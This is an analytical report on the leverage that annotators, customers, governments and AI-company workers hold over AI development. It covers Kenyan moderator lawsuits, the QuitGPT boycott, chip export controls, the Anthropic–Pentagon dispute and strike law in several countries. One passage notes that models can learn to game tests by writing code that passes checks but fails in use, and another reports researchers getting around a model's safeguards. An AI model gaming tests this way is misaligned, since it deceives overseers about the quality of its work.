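Even a very large contractor can lose its clients quickly. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, one of the biggest suppliers of training data, and hired its chief executive. Scale also worked for Meta's rivals, which had reason to fear that Meta would learn about their plans. Within days OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to leave too (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had already been reducing its use of Scale, so Meta's investment was not its only reason for leaving.

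About a month later, Scale laid off 200 employees, 14 percent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors (*Scale AI cuts 200 employees on the heels of Meta investment* (2025)). Scale described this as a restructuring to focus on business and government customers. There is no sign that OpenAI or Google had to delay a model because of the switch.

The episode is good evidence that labs can replace a supplier, but not that they can do without annotators. Competing contractors such as Mercor could take over the work, and they hire from much the same pool of people. Annotators would need to organize across several contractors to stop a lab from switching.

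### The Kenyan court cases

Kenyan moderators have tried to hold Meta responsible as well as its contractor, Sama. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. In 2019 Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a moderator who had organized a strike over pay and conditions, and in 2022 he sued Sama and Meta. Sama then gave up moderation and laid off its 260 moderators in Nairobi in January 2023. More than 180 of them sued, saying that they had lost their jobs for trying to form a union and that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, had blacklisted them (MyJoyOnline).

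In June 2023 Kenya's employment court blocked the layoffs and held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer" (NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the "true employer" of 260 moderators*). This interim ruling challenged one of the main benefits of outsourcing, that the client can avoid responsibility for the workers. The court also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care, according to DW's *Kenya*. But the moderators said they were not getting their wages. Settlement talks collapsed in October, and in December the court found that Meta was not in contempt.

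The moderators won again in September 2024, when the Court of Appeal confirmed that they could sue Meta in Kenya. The case has moved slowly since then. The employment court postponed a ruling in February 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In April a judge ordered witnesses who had given written evidence for Meta and Sama to appear for cross-examination (Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026)). The moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation in November.

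Sama had meanwhile kept labeling AI data for Meta. In February 2026, journalists reported that its workers were reviewing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people using the bathroom. Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. Sama tried to keep the business, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), but in April it announced 1,108 layoffs. HapaKenya (2026) mentions speculation that Meta wanted to distance itself from the scandal, while Sama blamed changes in its client's programs. If the speculation is right, workers who spoke to the press helped expose a serious privacy problem, and more than a thousand of their colleagues lost their jobs as a result.

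In November, Time (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating. A company in liquidation may have little money for former employees, so the moderators' compensation could depend on whether the courts make Meta pay.

### Unions and associations

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. The union has drawn attention to moderators' conditions but does not appear to have won a contract with any employer. A Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). The ruling may help the union recruit, but the union still needs an employer willing to bargain.

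The Data Labelers Association, also in Kenya, wants higher pay, mental health services, better benefits and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labeling pornography frame by frame. Koebler reports that the association recruited members at a large event in Nairobi in February 2026. No contractor seems to have met its main demands.

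A new group, Data Workers United, is trying to connect such efforts across countries. More than 100 people attended its online launch in late November 2026, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026). The group plans to build a network over two years, support workers in disputes and perhaps hold a world congress in the fall of 2027. It says it was inspired by the first moderators' strikes in Spain and by new works councils in Germany at TikTok and two outsourcing firms. Data Workers United could reduce the isolation that Sachenbacher describes, but it is still too small to organize a stoppage that a lab would notice.

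### Google's raters

Contractors employ most of the raters who judge Google's search results and the answers of its AI models. Raters at one contractor, Appen, campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union and in January 2023 won a raise from about $10 an hour to about $14. A year later Google decided to end its contract with Appen. The contract had provided about $83 million of Appen's $273 million revenue in 2023. The raters lost that work, though nothing shows that Google ended the contract because of the campaign.

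Raters at another contractor, GlobalLogic, edited and rated answers from Google's Gemini. They had more specialized skills, and many had advanced degrees or teaching experience. WIRED reported in September 2025 that those GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28–32 an hour, while those doing the same job through smaller agencies earned $18–22. Some joined the Alphabet Workers Union and compared their pay in workplace chat groups, which GlobalLogic then restricted. In August 2025 the company laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI.

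Two workers filed complaints with the federal labor board, alleging that GlobalLogic had retaliated against them for speaking up. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. Internal documents that WIRED saw suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' judgments to train a system to rate answers automatically. If so, the raters were helping to build a system that could replace them, and the longer they worked, the less effective a later strike would be.

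### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

Specialists have more marketplace bargaining power than generalists. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach AI models their jobs, and a doctor or lawyer with a good practice can easily turn down the offer. In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 people, a third of its annotation team. Most of them were generalists, and the company said it would increase its number of specialists tenfold.

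But a specialist who can get better pay may not be able to stop a project. The United States has about a million doctors, so a lab that needs 500 of them has to persuade only one in 2,000. A boycott would have to be almost complete to succeed. Many professionals also need the money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that the people doing this work include underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with advanced degrees who are struggling in the job market.

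Refusal would be more effective in a field with very few experts, or in a language that few educated people speak. A lab might then have to accept a weaker model in that field or language, though it could probably still release the model.

### Replacing human labels

Labs have also found ways to train models with fewer human judgments. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of answers using a written list of principles. The model's choices replaced human rankings of harmlessness, but people still ranked answers for helpfulness. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI feedback as much as those from a model trained on human feedback. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. A large raise for annotators would make this alternative even more attractive.

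For some tasks, a lab needs no human or AI judge. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, or check a math answer against the known one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through trial and error on such tasks, without human examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult high school math competition rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent during training.

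There is no such test for a good financial analysis or advertisement. According to 不懂经, AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work. An AI judge can use one list of criteria to grade thousands of answers. If these professionals stopped writing criteria, they would hold up training on new kinds of work, but the companies could keep using the lists they already had, which are a long buffer in the model.

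People still choose the principles, write many of the problems and check whether an AI judge agrees with human experts. They also catch models that learn to get high scores without doing the job, for example by writing code that passes a test but fails in ordinary use. Some of this work makes models safer as well as more capable. If annotators refused to do it, a lab might rely more on AI judges and release a model that fewer people had checked.

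## Customers and governments

A lab can replace an annotator within days, but not a customer who spends tens of millions of dollars a year. A government can do even more damage by blocking a lab's access to chips or ordering it to take a model offline. But large customers mostly want better and cheaper AI, and governments have usually used these powers against a rival country or a company that defied them.

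### A few large buyers and many small ones

Two customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Either could have taken away about $550 million a year by leaving. Some investors guessed the customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer competing models (程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*).

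Anthropic has since spread its sales more widely. In the third quarter of 2026, its five largest customers provided 21 percent of revenue, or about $39 million a day, by Sacra's figures. Those five companies could in principle agree to stop buying. About 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year provide about 74 percent of revenue, and 40 million small customers provide the other 26 percent. The small customers would find it much harder to cut revenue by as much as the five largest could, because four out of five would have to leave if they all spent the same amount.

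Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Any of the three could stop selling Claude, although many customers could then buy directly from Anthropic.

Cloud companies also depend on a few large buyers, and the biggest are often AI labs. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue from business customers. Anthropic expects its payments to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to reach $3.1 billion a month, though Fried says either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A lab therefore has much more leverage over its cloud provider than most businesses have over a lab. But a lab is unlikely to use it to slow AI development, because it needs the provider's computers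 to keep up with competitors.

### Contracts and switching costs

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and can leave quickly. According to Sacra, its contracts at the end of September guaranteed $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company had earned in the previous three months. By then, its commitments to suppliers and landlords had grown to about $895 billion.

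About $70 billion of those commitments fall due within a year, and Anthropic has $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It could probably still pay its bills for more than a year if a boycott eliminated all its revenue, but its share price and ability to borrow would suffer much sooner.

Switching also takes effort from the customer. A company that has built Claude into its software may have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and get a new security approval before it can use another model. Many companies reduce this effort by using several models at once. Sacra finds that they often move work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new versions come out. The legal software company Spellbook reportedly moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing product.

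Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another way to leave a frontier lab. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and American companies host Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the United States. These alternatives help customers negotiate a lower price from a frontier lab, but are much less useful to customers who want AI development to slow down. Once others have downloaded an open-weight model, neither its developer nor anyone else can withhold it.

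### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, the best-known consumer boycott of an AI company, began in early 2026. It asked people to cancel ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to President Trump's political group. Some supporters also objected that the US immigration agency ICE used an OpenAI model to screen résumés. At first about 17,000 people signed pledges, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

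The campaign grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just as Anthropic's talks with it collapsed. The table combines the campaign's own claims, which FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* and MediaPost relay, with app figures from The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

| Measure | Figure | Why it may overstate lost revenue |
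|---|---|---|
| People who took some action | 2.5 million | Includes people who only made a pledge or posted about the boycott |
| Canceled paid subscriptions | 1.5 million | The campaign's own count; some people may have come back |
| US uninstalls of the app | Up 295 percent | Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription |
| US downloads of the app | Down 13 percent | Most new users don't pay |

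Even if the campaign's count of cancellations is right, OpenAI could absorb the loss. If all 1.5 million people had paid $20 a month and never returned, the company would have lost $360 million a year. Its annualized revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the loss would have been less than 2 percent. Losing free users would have saved OpenAI some computing costs but also reduced its audience for advertisements. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time of the boycott and more than a billion by August.

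The backlash may still have had some influence. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added contract language against deliberately using its models to spy on Americans. Some OpenAI employees were also criticizing the deal, so the boycott was probably only one cause.

Many of the people who left went to a competitor. MediaPost reports that Claude rose from No. 131 in Apple's App Store at the end of January to No. 1. Users who wanted to reward Anthropic for setting limits on military use succeeded. But Anthropic also trains frontier models, so a Claude subscription funds AI development much as a ChatGPT subscription does. A boycott would reduce the industry's income only if people gave up paid AI or switched to something much cheaper.

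Disappointed businesses could reduce demand across the whole industry without organizing. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that the value they expected from AI "didn't arrive". But even large companies spend only a small share of their budgets on any one lab. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, which came to less than 0.1 percent of those companies' expenses. A company has little to gain by cutting such a small cost, and may worry that competitors will get more out of AI.

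### Weaponized interdependence

Governments don't fit well into Piven's theory, which explains how people without money or office can influence those who have them. A government that blocks a shipment of chips also withholds something that others depend on. But a government writes the rules and can order companies to take part instead of persuading them.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a better explanation of what states do. In a 2019 article in *International Security*, they described "weaponized interdependence", in which a state uses its position in a global network to coerce others. Money, information and goods tend to pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what goes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect. For example, the Belgian company SWIFT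 carries payment messages between most of the world's banks, and in 2012 the European Union made it disconnect Iranian banks.

The supply chain for AI chips has several such hubs. The United States, the Netherlands and China have each used one, and each target has found at least a partial way around it.

### American controls on chips

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls also cover chips that foreign fabs make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC in Taiwan.

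The chip shortage has affected Chinese developers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Even so, DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. DeepSeek achieved this partly by training more efficiently, and it may also have used distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers.

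Smuggling is another way around the controls. Researchers at the same center estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. China is also putting close to $100 billion into its own chip industry through a state fund. The controls have probably made Chinese AI development slower and more expensive, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody knows how fast it would have gone without them.

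Restrictions on chip sales to China have probably slowed AI development less worldwide than in China. TSMC's advanced production lines are full, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China usually goes to another buyer.

### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies have also rented chips they couldn't import. A data center in Malaysia, for instance, could buy Nvidia chips legally and let a Chinese lab use them over the internet. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this, so that data centers in third countries don't become a way around the existing limits (BIS, 2026).

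An exporter now needs a license if it knows chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. Data centers that work together as one system count as one data center.

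Data centers that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, or they may lose access to future chips. To stop chips from being diverted, the rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

It is too early to measure the rule's effect. A Chinese lab could try to rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centers, or conceal its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere. It could serve customers fairly well from scattered chips, but training a frontier model on them would be slow and difficult. The rule may therefore do more to delay new Chinese models than to take existing ones out of service.

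### Dutch machines and Chinese minerals

The Dutch government controls a narrower chokepoint, the export of ASML's chipmaking machines. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Netherlands has never let ASML ship one to China. The United States pressed the Dutch to refuse, and had some leverage because the machines contain American parts. In 2023 the Netherlands also began requiring licenses to export the best models of ASML's older type of machine.

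Chinese fabs responded by buying as many of the permitted machines as they could. China accounted for about 14 percent of ASML's sales in 2022 and 36 percent in 2024. SMIC has used older machines to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced working chips. The Dutch refusal has held for longer than most because no other company sells a substitute, though it has also given China a strong reason to develop one.

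China controls a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, lasers and polishing materials. It has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity to refine them, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week. In the deal that followed, China approved more exports, and the United States lifted new limits on selling chip design software to China.

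Car factories suffered more than AI companies because a chip needs only tiny amounts of rare earth metals. Manufacturers can also draw on stockpiles, and companies in the United States, Australia and Malaysia are expanding their own refining, though this will take years. A longer cutoff could affect the machines that make and cool chips, because many of those machines contain rare earth magnets.

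Countries depend on each other, as Emerson argued people do. China could use magnets to win concessions on software because American companies needed the magnets as badly as Chinese companies needed the software. This mutual dependence makes each government more careful about using its chokepoints, but the concessions they trade usually lead to more AI development.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

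Anthropic and the Pentagon each withheld cooperation from the other in a dispute over how the US military could use Claude. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply Claude to the military, but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials had previously reserved for companies they thought might help a foreign enemy.

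The government relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The California ruling did not change this outcome because it concerned a separate designation.

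On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had denied it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on November 20.

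Neither refusal put much pressure on the other side, because both sides could find substitutes. OpenAI, Google and other companies agreed to supply the Pentagon, although Google's staff had objected. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, so other customers more than made up for the lost contract. Anthropic may still have lost sales to companies that do military work because of the designation, and its prospectus lists the conflict with the Trump administration as a risk to investors (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026)).

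The designation may affect other companies more. Anthropic kept its limits and grew quickly, but demand for its models was unusually strong. A smaller supplier that refused the Pentagon might not survive the loss of its other defense customers.

### When a government might slow AI itself

The US government has already briefly stopped an American lab from offering its best models. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable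 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

The US government lifted the export control order on June 30. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the review would strengthen American leadership in AI. The order took effect faster than any strike or boycott could, but the government used it to get safeguards on two models and never asked Anthropic to stop developing new ones.

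A longer halt would conflict with the goals of national governments, which expect AI to bring economic growth and military strength and fear that a rival will gain them first. Even the United States, which restricts chip exports more than any other country, promotes chip sales abroad. Egan describes a 2025 agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

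Governments have given up valuable technologies before. Italy voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its remaining reactors after Fukushima. But both countries could get electricity in other ways, and neither had to worry that its neighbors would gain a military advantage by keeping their power stations. A government that halted AI development alone would have that worry. It might still do so after a disaster, particularly if voters blamed AI and threatened to remove the officials who had supported it. Piven's theory applies more directly to voters, because elected officials depend on their votes.

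Rival governments would lose less by stopping if they all agreed to stop, since none would expect to fall behind. Each would have to be confident that the others were complying. Large training runs are easier to monitor than most software because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. The United States and the Netherlands could help enforce the agreement by refusing chips and chipmaking machines to any country that broke it, through the export licensing they now use against China.

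## What the law allows workers to refuse

Employees who stop work over how customers use AI have little legal protection in the United States, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Refusing is rarely a crime, but their employer may be able to fire them. Workers who strike over their own pay, hours or safety have much better protection.

### Walking out in the United States

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces the act. In 1959, seven non-union machinists in Baltimore walked out of a freezing workshop after its furnace broke. Their employer fired them, but the Supreme Court sided with them in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962).

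AI engineers could walk out in the same way over unpaid overtime or software that tracks their typing. A protest over how a customer uses AI is different. In 2024, two Microsoft employees invited all their colleagues to a walkout, vigil and fundraiser at the company's headquarters to oppose its business with Israel. Security staff told them to move it to public property nearby, but they held it on campus and Microsoft fired them.

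In *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190* (2026), lawyers who advise the NLRB's regional offices concluded that the firings were lawful. They wrote that improving working conditions has to be one aim of a protest, though it need not be the main one. The invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to a months-old petition that included a demand about employees' safety, and the lawyers thought this connection was too indirect. They also rejected the argument that Microsoft's ties to Israel could hurt its profits and therefore its employees' pay. Under earlier rulings, section 7 does not cover attempts to change a company's product or general direction.

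Microsoft fired the two workers for holding an event on its property, not for refusing to work, but the same test of purpose applies to strikes. The memo is not binding, but it indicates how the agency's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, will probably treat similar cases (Decker (2026), in *September 4, 2026*). Hugh Murray, a labor lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, thinks a board under another administration could decide differently.

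Political protests sometimes pass the test. In 2017 the same division considered the case of Mexican-American workers who lost their jobs after joining the "Day Without Immigrants", a national day of absence from work. It concluded that they had acted for their own mutual aid and protection, according to Jackson Lewis' *NLRB GC*. By this reasoning, engineers have a good case if they strike because AI is replacing them, but probably not if they strike because they think AI could kill everyone, since the whole public shares their interest in preventing that.

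### Who has these rights

The act excludes supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgment to assign or direct other people's work. Many senior researchers lead teams, so a lab could argue that the act doesn't protect the people who would be hardest to replace.

Independent contractors are excluded too, which leaves out many data annotators. Annotators employed by an outsourcing firm have rights, but they may have to fight over which company must bargain with them. In April 2026 the NLRB ordered Google and its subcontractor Accenture Flex to bargain jointly with a union that Accenture's workers had voted for in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* explains that Google can now contest the decision in federal court, which a company can do only after refusing to bargain.

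### What strikers risk

Workers can lose their jobs even when their strike is protected. According to the NLRB's *The Right to Strike*, an employer can't fire people who strike for better pay or conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements, and the strikers then have to wait for a vacancy. Those who strike over an employer's violation of labor law can return even if the company must dismiss their replacements. In the model of leverage, permanent replacement raises substitution and makes a long strike riskier. It is a much weaker threat against researchers than against annotators.

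Strikers must also take reasonable precautions against imminent damage to the employer's property. This could matter at a chip factory or power plant, where walking out without warning might ruin equipment.

Employees generally lose protection if they refuse some tasks while staying on the job for pay, which the NLRB treats as a partial strike. OnLabor's *NFL Anthem Protests Highlight Another Flaw in Labor Law* explains that the NLRB objects because such workers create a condition that is "neither strike nor work". They keep their wages and avoid the risk of replacement that ordinary strikers accept. Repeated short strikes are usually unprotected as well if workers plan them as a series.

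There is a textual argument against this rule. The Michigan Law Review article *Partial Strikes and National Labor Policy* points out that Congress defined "strike" to include a deliberate slowdown. The NLRB has defended the rule by arguing that partial strikers are setting their own working conditions, which only a company and its union may do by agreement. OnLabor replies that this can't justify the rule where there is no union, because a nonunion employer sets conditions alone. The rule still stands, and it discourages the refusal that many AI engineers would find most natural, keeping their jobs but declining one project.

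### Contracts, products and other companies

A union gives workers more protection against arbitrary firing, but not a say in every company decision. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had dropped a nursing home as a client and dismissed the 35 employees who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract, only over the effects on its workers. The Court treated decisions about product design and advertising as even less subject to bargaining, because they affect employment only indirectly.

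A lab with a union would probably have to negotiate over transferring workers to a military project, but not over whether to accept the project. The union could still ask to discuss that decision, and the lab could agree. But a union that strikes to force agreement on a subject the lab isn't legally required to negotiate may break the law.

When a union signs a contract, it usually promises not to strike until the contract expires. Employees who break that promise can lose their jobs, with exceptions for abnormally dangerous conditions and some serious violations by the employer. The promise may also cover refusing to cross another union's picket line, according to the NLRB's *Important information about strikes*.

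Many of the people with the most leverage over AI development do not work for an AI company, and the ban on secondary boycotts affects them most. The ban prohibits a union from striking one employer to make it stop doing business with another. An electricians' union can strike a contractor for a raise, for example, but not to make the contractor stop working on a lab's data center.

A political motive doesn't exempt workers from the ban on secondary boycotts. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the American dockworkers' union told its members not to handle Soviet cargo. The union was protesting against a foreign government and wanted nothing from the shipping companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the refusal was an illegal secondary boycott because it hurt American businesses that had no part in the dispute.

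### A labor board with a new majority

The NLRB could not decide cases for most of 2025 because it had too few members. It now has four, three of them Republicans, according to Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026). By tradition, the Board overturns its own precedents only with three votes, which the Republicans now have. In *A New NLRB Majority*, Taft expects the changes to come case by case over the next one to two years.

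On September 23, 2026, the National Labor Relations Board ended special tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). It has since upheld a Tesla rule that restricted how employees could use company technology at a factory where some were organizing (Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*). Similar rules could seriously hinder organizing at AI companies, where staff do much of their talking on company chat systems.

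The general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants further changes. Her *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) lists 13 issues on which she has asked or will ask the Board to reconsider precedent, including which activities count as concerted. The Microsoft memo records her plan to challenge the decision that protects a protest even if only one of its several aims concerns the workplace. Regional offices must apply existing law until the Board changes it. Carey also reports that her staff have finished investigating 9,247 cases, more than half of the backlog she inherited. However, a charge filed in April 2024 accusing Google of retaliation was still open two years later, according to the NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024).

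The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is also becoming less independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to remove officers of agencies that carry out executive functions. In *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB*, the law firm Proskauer expects the same reasoning to apply to Board members. The law on protests by AI workers may therefore change more sharply after elections.

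Some unions now avoid the National Labor Relations Board. In October 2026, resident assistants at Stanford University canceled a union election the day before it was due to start. They had won the right to hold it, but feared that Stanford's appeal would let the Board end bargaining rights for student workers everywhere (OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*). The first union at an American frontier lab could also have to choose whether to avoid the Board, since a test case over AI might leave other workers with fewer rights.

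### The United Kingdom

In Britain, a strike usually breaks the employment contract, but the union is immune from being sued and its members are protected from dismissal if the strike meets certain conditions. The union must hold a ballot and give 10 days' notice. The strike must also be part of a trade dispute, which means it must relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as pay, working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. British workers who walked out without a union, as the seven machinists in Baltimore did, would have much less protection.

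Courts have often refused to protect industrial action when the dispute was mainly political. In 1983, telephone engineers at British Telecom refused to connect a new competitor, Mercury, to the network. Their union said it was protecting jobs, but the Court of Appeal found that the dispute was mostly about the government's policy of ending British Telecom's monopoly.

An earlier case is closer to the demands of Google DeepMind's staff. In 1977, BBC technicians threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked them, but Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that asking for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts could have made it a trade dispute. Five years later, Lord Cross, a judge in Britain's highest court, warned that a union can't turn just any cause into a trade dispute by writing it into a proposed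 contract. Parliament then narrowed the definition of a trade dispute further. A demand for an individual right to refuse military work would fall between the two judges' opinions, and no court appears to have ruled on one.

DeepMind's unions have applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for recognition. The committee can require an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, but not over anything else unless both sides agree, so Google is probably right that recognition would not oblige it to negotiate over military contracts. A union doesn't need recognition to call a lawful strike, though, so DeepMind staff could already hold a ballot over their own working conditions.

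The law that gave unions a right to enter workplaces took effect on October 30, 2026, and an employer that keeps refusing access can be fined up to £500,000. Google's agreement with Prospect lets the union reach more than 7,000 UK employees in person and online, as Stan reports. Google said it made the deal to comply with the new law, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026). Prospect hopes to sign up enough Google employees to win recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and the introduction of AI. It made a similar deal in September with Meta, which has about 5,000 UK staff. Access makes it easier to recruit people who have never thought about joining a union, but it doesn't expand what they can lawfully strike over.

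### South Korea

The maintenance duties that a court enforced against Samsung's unions in May 2026 apply to strikers throughout South Korea. Emergency arbitration, which the government considered in the same dispute, suspends a strike and allows the National Labor Relations Commission to eventually impose terms on both sides. The union then loses control over how long its strike lasts, which is one of its main sources of bargaining power.

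South Korea's "Yellow Envelope" amendments, in force since March 2026, have also helped workers by limiting damages claims over strikes. Such claims can frighten workers out of striking even when a strike would probably be lawful. The amendments take their name from a campaign for strikers at the carmaker SsangYong, whom a court had ordered to pay 4.7 billion won in damages. Supporters sent donations in yellow envelopes like those that once held Korean workers' wages.

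The amendments also widen the definition of an employer, so a company with real control over the working conditions of a subcontractor's staff may now have to bargain with them about those conditions. Cleaners or equipment technicians at a chip factory could take a demand to Samsung or SK hynix as well as to the smaller firm that pays them. The law also allows disputes over business decisions that affect working conditions. Those decisions could include layoffs caused by AI, but probably not chip sales to a military customer.

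### Two hundred engineers and a military contract

Suppose 200 engineers at an AI company, 30 of whom supervise other people, refuse to work on a new military contract. Their legal position depends on how they refuse and what they ask for.

| What the engineers do | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the military work but do their other tasks | Usually an unprotected partial strike, so the company can fire them | Can be lawful after a union ballot, if the dispute is mainly about their own terms; the company may withhold pay |
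| Stop all work until the company cancels the contract | Probably unprotected because of the purpose | Probably not a trade dispute, so a court could stop the union |
| Stop all work over longer hours or transfers the contract requires | Protected, but the company can replace them permanently | Lawful after a ballot and notice, with protection from dismissal |
| Resign | Lawful | Lawful after giving notice |

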